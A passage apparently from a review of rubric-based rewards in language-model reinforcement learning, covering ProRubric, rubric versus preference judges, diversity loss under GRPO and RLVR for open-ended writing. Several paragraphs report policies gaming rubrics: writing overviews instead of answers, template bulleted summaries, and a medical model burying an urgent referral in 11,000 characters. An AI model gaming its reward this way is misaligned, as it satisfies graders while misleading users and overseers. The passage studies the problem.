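Mahmoud and colleagues point to what rubrics reward. In their data, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct on inspection or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. They call this evidence correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

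Other papers describe cruder forms of the same behavior. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" regardless of the content. It drops a random part of the rubric at each training step so that no template reliably earns a high reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates an exploiting policy before training and repairs the rubric, and *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria during training once they no longer distinguish between responses.

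### Combining the criteria differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) blames the weighted sum more than the criteria. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored it on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation and on physicians' separate criteria for getting the decision right, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. After training, the score on the detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

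Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the second score, so length wasn't the cause. The team also edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, one group could contain the formula, the dose, the reason for partial correction and the pitfall, which have a total weight of 3.6. Another could contain the remaining explanations, which have a total weight of 1.7. Response A still earns 3.6/5.3 = 0.68, but B now earns 1.7/5.3 = 0.32.

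With this change, the score on the physicians' criteria ended at 36.8 instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The detailed score rose to 35.0. Having the judge grade the original list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss, about as much as ProRubric did. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single grade works better than a sum, and it suggests that much of the benefit comes from no longer rewarding each item separately.

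In four domains, two judge models compared responses from an untrained model with responses from one trained with the ordinary weighted sum. The judges saw no rubric. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the untrained model, which was highest in medicine.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
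| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In writing, the most open-ended of the four, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Its score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. A piece of writing may have no single decision that outweighs everything else, so scoring it by adding up its merits does less harm. In science the judges flatly disagreed, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

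SFT was again competitive. The 4B model trained on example responses released with the same rubrics scored 63.9 on WritingBench. It scored higher than the model given ordinary rubric training on a creative writing test (35.5 versus 35.0) and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests (21.6 versus 17.3). ProRubric did better than SFT on both writing tests but not on Arena-Hard.

Two other papers from late 2026 confirm that the scoring method matters. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), training on the original rubric scores raised a 7B model's WritingBench score by 2.5 points, while combining the same judge's scores differently raised it by 8.9, averaged over three runs. *MatrixReward* (2026) has the judge compare responses in pairs under each criterion. This averaged 63.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 when the judge scored each response alone, with the rest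 of the method unchanged.

### Rubrics against preference models

DeepSeek used preference models for general tasks in the last stage of training R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has since dropped reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it now uses prompts with rubrics and a *generative reward model*, which writes out an evaluation before giving a score. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this gives robust scoring with few human annotations. But a policy that grades itself may miss its own mistakes, so the report is better evidence of where practice is heading than of how well the method works.

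Researchers have mostly compared the two kinds of judge on fixed sets of response pairs. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) includes such a comparison. The figures are the average accuracy in picking the better response on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Preference-trained, single score | 79.1 |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7B | Preference-trained, single score | 77.4 |
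| RubricRM, 8B | Writes a rubric | 76.3 |
| RubricARROW, 8B | Writes a rubric | 73.9 |
| RubricARM, 8B | Writes a rubric | 72.2 |
| RightDiff, 8B | Lists differences, then writes a rubric | 81.1 |

Writing a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee better judgment. Three of the four rubric-writing judges did worse than the two preference-trained ones, although two of those three beat both on RM-Bench, which is designed to catch judges that favor style over content. RightDiff is ahead by 2.0 points. It is trained with a different kind of gold label, which records which of two responses people preferred. The reward is 0 if the judge picks the other response. If it picks the preferred one, the reward depends on how well the differences it listed match verified ones, so that it can't earn the full reward just by picking the longer response.

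A judge's performance on fixed pairs isn't enough to predict what a policy will learn from it. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), GRPO with a judge called Rubric-ARM raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 52.9 to 62.0, but the gain shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5 when the benchmark corrected for style. Strict accuracy on IFEval's explicit constraints fell from 72.1 to 63.4. The policy had apparently learned to produce answers that look better to a judge while following instructions less well. The paper's own method, which gives the judge tools for gathering evidence, improved scores on both benchmarks.

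The direct comparison in policy training is still the one by Jiang and colleagues, where the rubric judge and the preference-trained model finished within half a point of each other. The rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger one might have done better.

### What happens to variety

A judge that accepts every good answer removes the penalty for variety but doesn't reward it. GRPO can also magnify a trivial preference, just as it magnifies small differences between poor bounding boxes. Suppose a policy writes two equally good kinds of story, and the judge consistently gives one kind 0.80 and the other 0.79. In a group with four of each, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four right and four wrong answers in mathematics. Unless the KL penalty prevents this, the policy will drift toward the higher-scoring kind.

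*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that training on a single score with methods including GRPO erodes diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations, which score outputs individually, can't detect this loss because each output of a collapsed policy can be excellent.

This limits what *BLEUBERI* can show about creativity. On creative tasks, the 7B model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 after SFT, which Chang and colleagues take as evidence that BLEU doesn't harm creative ability. But these scores come from grading one response per prompt. Other results in the paper show signs of uniformity. The BLEU-trained 3B model opened 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", and the version trained with the reward model opened 70.6% with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references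 contain "Certainly!", so BLEU can't have taught it directly. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency in the base model.

Jiang and colleagues measured variety by sampling five responses to each prompt and calculating how much their wording overlapped, where a lower figure means more variety. The figure was 24.0 with the reward chain, 23.9 with the preference-trained model and 23.7 for Qwen's official instruction-tuned model. So copying keywords from a reference left the wording about as varied as the alternatives did. However, five stories with the same plot in different words would also score well on this measure.

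### Can verifiable rewards train open-ended writing?

Jiang and colleagues write that RLVR "fails in open-ended generation tasks". The argument about k good answers supports this claim if they mean exact match with one stored response. If they mean that no fixed rule can supply a useful reward, their own method is a counterexample, and BLEU is a weaker one.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary answer checking on mathematics problems alone, and its average on the five open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6. Random rewards on open-ended prompts raised it only to 11.0. Much of the gain from mathematics training may come from learning to finish an answer properly, because the base model was very poor at following instructions. Training on half mathematics and half open-ended prompts, each with its own rules, raised the open-ended average to 30.7 and gave the same mathematics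 score as training on mathematics alone.

These rules are useful in fewer cases than the results suggest. They measure resemblance to a reference, so they require a model or person who already writes well to supply the references. They have worked for policies of up to 8 billion parameters learning from stronger models, but they offer no obvious way for a policy to write better than its references.

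Rubrics can in principle reward a response that is better than any reference, but they are verifiable only in a looser sense. Gunjal and colleagues present RLVR as the special case of their formula with a single criterion. This is algebraically correct, but in RLVR c is a fixed comparison with a gold label, whereas in a medical rubric it is a model's judgment. The difference matters little when a judge checks whether a response recommends about 150 mEq, which is close to comparing a short answer with a gold label. It matters more when the judge decides whether an explanation is clear, because there is nothing definite to compare it with.
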